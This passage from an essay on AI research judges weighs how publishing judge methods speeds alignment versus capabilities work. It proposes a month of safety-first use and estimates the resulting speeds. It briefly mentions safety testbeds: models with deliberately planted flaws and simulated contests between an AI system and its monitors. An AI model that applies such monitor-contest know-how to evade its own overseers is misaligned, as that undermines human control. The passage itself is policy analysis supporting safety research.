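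Other companies have been more open about judges. Researchers at Amazon and Meta published detailed methods for training a model on predicted results and on rubrics, and OpenAI described how it built and tested a judge for replications. Anthropic also published its studies of automated alignment research. These publications let alignment researchers study the methods and their failures, but capabilities researchers can read them too.

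There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The ten-area forecast suggests that companies use each new AI model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and that they reserve a share of their computing power for automated safety research. A company could treat a new judge the same way. In the model, alignment research would go no faster during that month than if both fields had received the judge at once. But capabilities research would stay at a speed of 3.57 instead of rising to 5.26, so it would advance less, by about 1.7 months of work at the old pace.

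The forecast also recommends building more measurable tests for safety, such as models with deliberately planted flaws and simulated contests between an AI system and its monitors. A judge trained on these tests would favour alignment more than a general judge of papers or ideas would, since its scores depend on safety tasks. Some of the benefit would still reach AI development in general, because the techniques for making one judge reliable often work for others.
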